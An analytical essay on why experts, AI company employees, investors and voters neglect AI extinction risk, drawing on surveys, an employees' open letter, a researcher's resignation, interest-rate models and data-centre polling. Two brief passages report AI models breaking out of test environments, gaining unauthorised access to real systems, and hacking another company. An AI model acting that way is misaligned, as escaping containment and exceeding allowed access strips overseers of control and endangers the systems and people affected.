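Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) A third knew little or nothing about the alignment problem. Yet *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

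This ignorance is less surprising given the last two rows of the table, which show that about four in ten of these experts also knew little about two standard ideas in their own field. Researchers specialise, and someone who builds image classifiers may gain no more professionally from learning about instrumental convergence than about Markov random fields. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means.

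About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% of respondents agreed but knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Like the woman whom a pollster asked about engineered viruses, they seem to accept the danger without having studied it closely. Probably nothing in their work required them to know the concept. The effort of learning it can't have stopped them, because the definition is only one sentence long.

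### Which came first

The experts who knew more were somewhat more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, a weak relationship that accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

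Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also attended. They know these concepts from their work, and they were far more worried than the others. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the safety researchers could account for much of the gap.

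Even if the relationship holds among other researchers, the causation could run in either direction. People may be unworried because they haven't read the arguments, or they may not read them because they already think they're weak. For example, 42% agreed that human-level AI "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Someone who believes this expects little benefit from studying how to control it.

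Persuasion could also produce the relationship by filtering readers, even if the arguments were worthless. Suppose that 800 researchers read an introductory argument that convinces half of them at random. The 400 who are convinced read a second argument, which convinces 200 of them, and those 200 read a third, which convinces 100. Half of the 200 people who read all three arguments are now worried, while the 400 who stopped after the first are all unworried.

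An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention human extinction. Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant.

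This is some evidence against the idea that experts are unworried only because they haven't read the arguments. It is weak, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. Some readers paid attention to the passage and still disagreed with it. One complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered drama instead of evidence.

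Many researchers also consider the danger real without having studied it. Field cites a much larger survey of NeurIPS authors, by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Both surveys predate the events of 2026 described below, and opinions may have changed since.

### When it makes sense not to listen

A person can refuse to examine an argument without having judged it weak. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this habit in the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments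 about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

The habit has a basis in probability theory. A persuasive case for a claim is evidence only if people can make one more often for true claims than for false ones. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that some new technology will destroy humanity, and that clever people can make a persuasive case for 90% of true claims of this kind and 60% of false ones. Hearing a persuasive case should raise her estimate only to about 1.5%.

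Like the geologist with too many false alarms, the persuasive speaker gives her little reason to act differently. She could learn more by checking the claim herself, but if each check took 100 hours, checking 20 claims would take a full working year.

Alexander's readers might expect a person with this habit to agree that an argument makes sense without changing her mind. Field's participants behaved rather like this. They generally responded favourably to the passages but hardly changed their opinions.

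Alexander mostly trusts his own judgement, though, and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. An AI researcher can't make the same excuse for arguments about how AI systems behave, but she may be able to make it for arguments about what a superhuman AI would do with its power, since nobody has experience of that.

The policy also depends on somebody else having checked the arguments. Alexander could rely on archaeologists, and he notes that doctors can wait for institutions to evaluate new studies. If AI researchers all assume that their colleagues have examined the arguments for extinction risk, their shared calm is not evidence that the arguments are wrong, and members of the public who are reassured by it are relying on people who haven't looked.

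Distrust of clever arguments also doesn't justify ignoring events. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. A researcher can learn from these incidents without deciding whether a persuasive speaker has fooled her, though the incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone.

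The size of the possible loss is a less convincing reason to abandon the policy, because anyone can invent a claim with even higher stakes. In "Pascal's mugging", for example, a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify paying. Alexander has never heard a coherent rebuttal, and has never met anyone who fully accepts the argument and lives by it. He recognises that ignoring strange arguments has a drawback. People who take them seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but only they can discover that everybody else has made a basic mistake.

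### Employees of AI companies

People who build the most advanced AI systems can hardly avoid hearing about the danger. They may still do nothing about it because each of them has little influence and a large salary at stake, and these two reasons are hard to tell apart.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have about 26,000 employees between them, according to one count from LinkedIn. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone would fall by 5 percentage points if they all resigned, and that each resignation contributed equally. One engineer's resignation would reduce the risk by about 1 in 525,000. If she values avoiding her own death at $5 million, resigning is worth about $10 to her. If it would cost her $300,000 a year in pay, a purely selfish engineer should stay, no matter how likely she thinks disaster is.

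If she also cares about strangers, giving each of 8 billion people 1% of the weight she gives herself, her resignation is worth about $760 million. Like the nuclear campaigner in the 1980s, she can then excuse herself only by believing that her action would achieve almost exactly nothing or might do harm. Both beliefs are reasonable, because the company could replace her within weeks and the new engineer might care less about safety.

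But she could also lose $300,000 a year if she gave up these beliefs. She may therefore accept a weak argument for staying, much as participants in the laboratory games left a button unclicked and took the larger payment. Low efficacy and motivated avoidance both predict that she will stay in her job and think little about the consequences, so if she does, we can't tell which is responsible. Cases in which employees could have more influence, or in which one of them gave up the money, help distinguish the two.

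### What employees did together

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development. According to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, 1,224 employees had signed within about a day.

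The letter gives low efficacy as the reason nobody has slowed down alone. Every company and country, it says, is under intense competitive pressure not to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same point with a standard problem from game theory. A company that slows down alone loses business to rivals that carry on, and the danger stays almost as large as before. If all the companies slow down together, none falls behind and the danger may shrink considerably. Each company's efficacy therefore depends on what the others do, and the signers were asking for a way to act together.

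Similarly, one unknown engineer's signature achieves almost nothing, but a list of signatures that includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is news. Both companies endorsed the letter, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow AI development. He might have said so anyway, since OpenAI had just learned that its own model had hacked another company. The letter had not asked for any immediate change, and its effect on the pace of development was not yet visible.

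The letter is good evidence that many insiders pay attention to the danger, but it shows less about how great they think the danger is. It never mentions extinction, and thezvi argues that its careful wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. The Decoder reports that the signers disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown, while another OpenAI employee stressed that he did not favour stopping.

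Most employees did not sign. On the first evening, the signers made up 9.8% of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These are rough figures based on LinkedIn headcounts, which include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. The other employees may have disagreed, not heard of the letter yet, or not cared.

Fear of the consequences could have kept some people from signing, even though it took seconds and senior managers had signed too. An unofficial copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains 1,134 names and descriptions. Of these, 267 are anonymous, so almost a quarter of those who had signed by then withheld their names.

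### A resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, also signed. Six weeks later he resigned and wrote publicly that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and Mint reports that employees had to stay for six before they received any of their shares, so he gave up a large financial reward by leaving when he did.

He attributes others' decisions to stay to both inattention and low efficacy. According to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the risks. He thought that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that no one would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. This is one man's impression, but he had worked at both companies.

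*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger evidently did not need to deny the danger to work there. Two people can accept the same warning but choose differently because they disagree about where they can do more good.

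Coxon's case is an imperfect test of whether money keeps people quiet. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he still held shares in OpenAI. The article also says that other researchers who left over safety had typically done so after years in the job, once they owned their shares. Money may have delayed them, or they may have needed years to change their minds.

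He also had more influence than the engineer in the calculation above. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports he accepted that his departure alone would not slow the race. But his announcement reportedly drew more than 100 million views, which an engineer who left quietly could not have done. The next person to resign will probably get less attention.

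### A bet that nobody can collect

Investors usually earn money by knowing things before other people do. An investor who learns early that a company will fail can sell its shares or bet that their price will fall, but there is no comparable bet on human extinction. A contract that paid $1 million upon extinction would be worthless even to a buyer who was certain of winning, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

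She can't protect herself by choosing different investments either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that a higher probability of extinction proportionally reduces the value of all assets that pay out on the same future date by the same amount. Their relative prices stay the same, so she gains nothing by swapping one for another. As with limited liability, her loss is the same however carelessly she invested. The argument assumes that investors don't care who owns their assets after extinction.

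Investors can profit from other people's fear of extinction. An investor who expects the public to become frightened of AI might sell shares in AI companies before it does. But this rewards her for predicting public opinion, and she would make the same profit if the fear were groundless, so it gives her little reason to find out whether AI will kill everyone.

### Why a believer should save less

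Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the probability of extinction should affect how much people save. Someone who doubts that she will be alive in ten years has less reason to save for that time, so she should spend more now, borrowing if she can. If enough people try to do this, lenders become scarce and the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate has to rise until saving is attractive again.

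The standard model of saving makes this exact. Let *c*₀ be what a person spends this year and *c*₁ what she will spend next year if she survives. In a year when she spends *c*, an extra dollar brings her satisfaction *c*^(−γ), where γ measures how quickly that satisfaction falls as she spends more. She multiplies next year's satisfaction by β, a number slightly below 1, because she is impatient. Let *h* be the probability that everyone dies during the year, and *r* the real interest rate.

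If she saves a dollar, she gives up *c*₀^(−γ) now. With probability 1 − *h* she is alive next year to spend 1 + *r* dollars. She has saved the right amount when the two sides balance:

c₀^(−γ) = β(1 − h)(1 + r) · c₁^(−γ)

If her spending grows by a fraction *g* between the two years, then

1 + r = (1 + g)^γ / [β(1 − h)]

For small numbers, the interest rate is roughly her rate of impatience plus γ*g* plus *h*. The table uses γ = 2 and β = 0.99.

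| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly probability of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 22.2% |

The last row shows why the argument doesn't depend on whether AI turns out well. People who expect AI to make them rich also have little reason to save, because they would need the money less later. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that either belief should raise interest rates. In an earlier blog post, they pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly wrong.

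Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not expect AI to kill everyone soon. They are much weaker evidence against a moderate fear of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction over 30 years, spread evenly, is about 0.35% a year, so it would raise the 30-year rate by about a third of a percentage point. Changes in inflation, government borrowing or growth could easily hide an increase that small. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points and would be harder to miss.

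An individual saver also gains little by acting on a moderate fear. Suppose she has $100,000 to divide between the present and her retirement, earns no interest, and values each 1% increase in spending equally in both periods. If she is sure to survive, she should spend half now. If she learns there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires, she should spend about $52,600 now. This change benefits her only as much as a gift of about $140 would. If the chance were 50%, adjusting her spending would be worth about $5,800.

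The argument about interest rates gives most investors only a weak reason to learn about extinction risk. Someone with $100,000 would lose more than she gained if she spent a week studying AI safety to discover a 10% risk. A fund manager with $1 billion could apply the same research to far more money, but her clients would benefit only by withdrawing money and spending it, which would reduce her fees.

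### What bond markets have done

Andrews and Farboodi studied whether news about AI changes interest rates. The latest version of their paper, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds, including inflation-protected bonds, fell around these dates. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the falls lasted about six weeks. In the abstract of an earlier version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, they also reported falls in corporate bond yields.

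The researchers also checked whether forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner after each release, as a sign that the release was good news for AI progress. The falls were concentrated around the releases that brought the forecast date closer. They remained when the researchers excluded any one, two or three releases, so a few coincidences are less likely to explain them.

Investors therefore seem to pay attention to AI and to think that it could affect more than AI companies' profits. But yields moved in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. In the simple model, the average release reduced expected annual growth in spending by about 0.05 percentage points, or reduced by about 0.1 points the yearly probability of either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings.

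It would be odd if faster progress towards powerful AI made investors think both extremes less likely. The effects also add up to an implausible total. If all 30 releases had lasting effects of this size, they would have cut the yearly probability by almost 3 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with a yearly probability at least that high, which amounts to a chance of about 60% over 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi do not claim this, and they followed yields for only a few weeks after each release.

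They discuss several other explanations. Good news about AI may enrich shareholders and worry bondholders, such as workers who fear for their jobs, and the bondholders may then save more. The wealthy may also save much of what they gain, which increases demand for safe assets. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean investors expect less growth. In related work, Kung and colleagues propose that AI could improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer. In each case, yields could fall while investors became more optimistic about growth, and perhaps even more afraid of extinction.

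The measured effect of AI news on yields may also depend on which releases are studied. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fall after releases of models that companies keep under their own control, but rise after releases of models that anyone can download. The overall effect across both kinds of release may therefore be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's sample suggests, although they found similar results when they added releases by Meta and DeepSeek, two companies known for downloadable models.

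The link between growth and interest rates is open to doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth comes in different kinds, so faster growth need not affect rates as the simple model assumes. Chow and colleagues have since found that medium-term real interest rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth, which supports that part of their argument. Economists have no comparable evidence for extinction, because no country has faced a known probability of it that they could compare with its interest rates.

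Even a perfect measure of how much extinction risk bond prices reflect would not reveal the cause of any neglect. A low figure might mean that investors had studied the danger and dismissed it, or that they had never looked into it because so few of them could make money from the answer.

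## The public and AI catastrophe in 2025 and 2026

Most citizens have even less reason than investors to find out whether AI could kill everyone. Few have large investments to rearrange or a job at an AI company to give up. Downs's argument about voters also applies here. A citizen's opinion about AI risk, like her opinion about monetary policy, has almost no effect on what happens, so she loses almost nothing by ignoring the subject.

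This argument is easily confused with Caplan's rational irrationality, which concerns comfortable beliefs rather than missing knowledge. If a mistaken opinion does no harm to the person who holds it, she can believe whatever she finds pleasant or whatever her friends admire. She may dismiss AI risk because worrying about it sounds unhinged, or because her pension includes shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Rational irrationality could also lead people to exaggerate the danger, since some enjoy sounding serious and predicting the end of the world harms them no more than dismissing the idea.

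### What ten hours could achieve

Suppose a woman spends ten hours learning about AI and writing to her representatives, and values her time at $25 an hour, or $250 in total. Suppose this lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 10 billion, which would be her share if ten million people did the same and together lowered the chance by a tenth of a percentage point. If she values her own life at $13 million, roughly the figure American regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, her expected benefit is about a tenth of a cent. To break even, she would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 52,000 on her own.

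If she counts all 8 billion people equally, the expected benefit is about $10 million. The effort is still worthwhile if she gives a stranger more than roughly 1/40,000 of the weight she gives herself. Someone at that threshold would pay only about $310 to save a stranger's life.

The figure of 1 in 10 billion is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. The table shows how much the results depend on this figure.

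| Her effort lowers the chance of catastrophe by | Benefit to herself | Benefit if she counts everyone equally | Smallest weight on a stranger that justifies the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 cents | $104 million | about 1/400,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.13 cents | $10.4 million | about 1/40,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0013 cents | $104,000 | about 1/400 |
| 1 in 100 trillion | almost nothing | $1,040 | about 1/4 |
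| 1 in 1,000 trillion | almost nothing | $104 | none is enough |

If the chance is 1 in a trillion, the effort is worthwhile only for someone who would pay about $31,000 to save a stranger, and most people probably wouldn't. The calculation also assumes that she cares 8 billion times as much about 8 billion deaths as about one, and few people do.

She may also be unsure which action helps. Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown, while President Trump has resisted one for fear that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Suppose she writes a letter in favour of strict rules, and it has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10 billion and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average effect is a tenth of what it would be if she were sure the letter lowered the risk, so it is worth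 writing only if she gives strangers more than about 1/4,000 of the weight she gives herself. If the odds are 50–50, the average effect is zero, and the letter isn't worth writing however much she cares about strangers.

But an altruist who thinks the odds are 50–50 has a strong reason to keep reading. If she counts everyone equally, study that let her pick the helpful side 55% of the time would be worth about $1 million to her. A purely selfish person can stay ignorant simply because her influence is tiny, but someone who cares about strangers must also believe that study would teach her next to nothing or that even a well-chosen action would have almost no effect.

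### Hearing about AI

If people stay ignorant because learning takes effort, they should know more once information becomes easier to get, and news about AI has been hard for Americans to avoid since 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, the share who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, when 95% had heard at least a little.

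The increase then seems to have slowed. In February and March 2026, 78% of Americans had heard at least "a moderate amount" about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In June and July the figure was 76%, well within the margin of error (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). These figures aren't comparable with Pew's, because "a moderate amount" is a lower threshold than "a lot". The second Annenberg survey ended on 19 July, nine days before employees of AI companies published their open letter, so it doesn't measure how people responded to the warnings that followed.

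The rise up to 2025 fits the effort explanation, but it's weak evidence against denial because most news about AI is not about extinction. Someone can read a lot about chatbots and still skip every article on human survival.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were very rare throughout this period. They peaked in late May 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction risk. An international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on them. A smaller peak in "AI extinction" searches in August 2025 coincided with a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

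A search takes seconds, so effort can't explain why so few people looked up "AI extinction". They may have expected to learn nothing useful, thought the idea far-fetched or preferred not to think about it. A general dislike of frightening subjects is a less likely explanation, because people did search about chatbots and suicide, and few subjects frighten a parent more. A parent who reads about chatbots and suicide can also talk to her child that evening. People may therefore have searched less about extinction because they felt unable to do anything about it (low efficacy), though curiosity about a particular tragedy could also explain the surge in searches about suicide.

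Breznitz thought the best evidence that adults were in denial about nuclear war was that adolescents seemed more worried about it. Younger adults are now more worried than older ones about how fast AI is developing, according to the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times article describes. But in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Older people may worry less because they know less about AI, not because they are in denial.

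### Worry and votes

People who learn about a danger but see no way to reduce it can be expected to worry more about it without giving it much priority. Americans' survey answers in 2026 show this kind of gap between worry and priority.

| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| AP-NORC, October | It is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control | About 80% |
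| Annenberg, June and July | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% |
| Pew, October | AI is very important to my vote in the midterm elections | 44% |
| Pew, October | The economy is very important to my vote | 84% |

AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues in the October survey by Pew Research Center (2026), just behind gun policy. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since agreeing that the government should do something is easier than saying the issue will affect one's vote. Pew also surveyed registered voters, while the other two organisations surveyed adults in general.

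Outright disbelief is a poor explanation for the low priority. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). But "could" covers a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that in other polls the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. Someone who wants AI to stay under human control may also be thinking of self-driving lorries rather than extinction. Many people may therefore accept that the danger exists but give it low priority because they think it improbable.

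Many voters were worried about the economy, but that did not force them to give AI a lower rating. Pew asked about each issue separately, so voters could call all 16 very important. This weakens the seemingly obvious explanation that AI was competing with other worries. That explanation overlaps with rational inattention, which also assumes that people can't think hard about everything.

Unlike the other accounts, low efficacy explains how a voter could think AI the greatest danger in the world and still truthfully say that it wasn't very important to her vote. Voters can use an election to do something about AI only if the candidates differ on it, and in the AP-NORC poll about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the subject. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better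 than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% thought she would have done about the same as Trump, the highest share for any area. In Downs's formula, *D* (how much better off the voter would be if the better candidate won) is close to zero for anyone who sees no difference between the parties.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, talked to the AP about the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Fiske would probably have called this a reasonable judgement, while Breznitz might have called it the last stage of denial, in which a person accepts the danger but not the responsibility. The polls can't show which of them would be right.

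The polls also don't show that knowledge of AI caused the gap between worry and political priority. From 2022 to 2025, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 21 points, yet Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60% in various polls. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of frequent users. When the researchers considered use and awareness together, only use predicted a less negative outlook. More people worry about AI than treat it as a political priority, as the low-efficacy account predicts, but they may have been worried before they learned much about it.

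### What the exit polls measured

Voters seemed to give the issue more weight in the midterm elections of November 2026. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called it "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. The total of 56% is noticeably higher than the 44% in Pew's survey a few weeks earlier.

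But the issue also included data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI systems. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the issue as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only the data centres. A voter angry about a building site near her home and one who feared extinction would have given the same answer, and the poll doesn't show how many of each there were.

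CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, because different outlets may be reporting the same interviews. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) says that one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations.

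Voters also readily called issues a "major factor." About nine in ten said this of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living, according to CBS News's exit-poll overview (2026). When asked to pick the single most important issue, voters chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy. The exit polls are therefore compatible with Pew's finding that AI mattered to many voters but was rarely their main concern.

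### The data centre down the road

If inattention is rational, people should pay more attention to a danger when they can do something about it. For comparison, residents can oppose a data centre by speaking at planning meetings, pressing local officials and sometimes voting on the project directly, and their opposition grew quickly.

| Date | Pollster | Support a data centre in their area | Oppose it |
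|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | 51% | 26% |
| December 2025 | Change Research | 36% | 52% |
| February and March 2026 | Annenberg | 21% | 49% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | 25–26% | 65% |
| June and July 2026 | Annenberg | 14% | 61% |

Change Research (2026), a polling firm, and Annenberg both found a large shift in opinion on local data centres. Their figures are not directly comparable, because a quarter or more of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed the centres. In Annenberg's surveys, opinion changed more on this question than on any other about AI, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

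Public attention to data centres also rose. In December 2025, most Americans had heard little or nothing about new data centres, according to Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*. A month later, 25% had heard a lot, 50% a little and 25% nothing, according to Pew Research Center's *Three-quarters of Americans have heard about data centers* (2026). The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that the share of voters who were "very aware" of data-centre construction rose from 37% to 45% between February and May 2026.

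Local opposition to data centres also had visible results. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reported in August that it had disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres. In November, 41 local measures to restrict them were on ballots in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in all but one, according to a count cited by The Free Press Journal.

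A local vote can be worth far more to a selfish person than ten hours spent on AI catastrophe. Suppose a town has 2,000 voters, and the share who oppose a data centre is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. The chance of a tie is about 1 in 200. If the data centre would leave a resident $10,000 worse off, information certain to correct her vote would be worth about $50 to her, compared with a tenth of a cent in the earlier example. But many of these votes were probably not close. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community, and when opinion is that lopsided, one ballot almost never changes the result. Residents may have had more influence before the vote, when they persuaded officials to hold one.

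### Near, certain or within reach

Nearness and certainty could also explain why people pay more attention to data centres than to extinction. If a company builds a data centre near their homes, residents are certain to live with it, while extinction is uncertain and has never happened. A person who considered only how near and how likely a harm was, and not whether she could prevent it, would also pay more attention to the data centre.

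Several findings favour this explanation. Support for a nearby data centre depended more on expected quality of life in the community than on any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Change Research found that voters were least opposed to data centres in the country as a whole, more opposed to those in their own area and most opposed to those on land near their homes. Residents usually also have more influence over a site near their homes than over national policy, so this pattern can't show whether closeness or influence matters more.

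Nearness alone explains the timing less well. In March 2025, half of voters supported data centres in their area, and a year later only a quarter did. Companies were planning more data centres, which brought the harm closer to more people. But residents also saw other towns win fights against them, and may have learned that resistance worked. The polls don't separate these two effects.

The ballot measures suggest a better test, because some were binding bans or temporary halts and others were advisory votes urging officials to act. If efficacy drives attention, residents facing a binding vote should have learned more about data centres than residents who had a similar site nearby but only an advisory vote. If nearness drives it, both groups should have learned about the same amount.

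Some people think the anger over data centres is really about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fear of being replaced by AI, as well as their anger about energy prices and corruption. Breznitz similarly suggested that people redirected their fear of nuclear war towards nuclear power plants. CBS News found some support for the link between views of AI and data centres. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them.

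Other evidence suggests that fear of AI plays a smaller part. When Change Research mentioned AI in its national question about data centres, opposition was only slightly higher (55% rather than 51%), and mentioning it in the questions about local sites made almost no difference. In the summer Annenberg survey, people who used AI heavily and took a milder view of its effects were about as opposed to local data centres as people who never used it (60% and 64%). Views of AI barely changed between the two Annenberg surveys, so growing fear can't explain the 12-point rise in opposition. Perhaps people already feared AI and began to oppose data centres once they could act on that fear, but then efficacy would again explain when they acted.

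The heavy users are also relevant to Caplan's claim that people hold comfortable beliefs when being wrong does them little harm. Someone who enjoys using AI and wrongly believes it will be good for the country suffers almost no harm from that belief, but wrongly believing that a data centre will be good for her street could leave her living beside a noisy building. Caplan's theory would predict both her optimism about AI's effect on the country and her opposition to a data centre near her home. However, she may simply think that AI is useful and that data centres are unpleasant to live near, which are consistent views.

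Public attention to data centres is weak evidence of public attention to human extinction. Few residents could expect to make humanity safer by blocking one data centre, and some analysts expect companies to move such projects to other states.

### Testing what people respond to

Polls record people's existing opinions, so they can't show how people would respond to a warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that relatively few researchers have studied how audiences change their minds after hearing the arguments about extinction.

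*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and disinformation. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

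The study found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People remained much more worried about present harms, according to the full abstract in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

On average, these participants became more concerned after a warning. This is evidence against strong denial, because people who reject a threat to protect themselves should resist a warning or become less concerned. The experiments also count against the version of the competing-worries explanation in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so that a new fear reduces the others. But reading a headline in a paid survey takes almost no effort, and participants could add a worry without giving up any time for it, so the results don't show whether they would later choose an article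 about extinction over one about jobs.

The experiments fit the effort explanation fairly well, because people used the information when researchers showed it to them. Disbelief could also explain the answers if the headlines slightly raised people's very low estimates of the risk. The low-efficacy explanation predicts that people will do little about the risk, but not whether their concern will rise.

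In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the communications agency Blue State, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to do something such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, followed by those about weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

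This method, called maximum difference scaling, measures only how messages compare. A low score means people found the other messages more compelling, so even the weakest of the 18 might persuade some people to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the poor result partly on mortality avoidance. They rely on terror management theory, according to which people reminded that they will die defend themselves by minimising or rejecting the message. They also think people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI.

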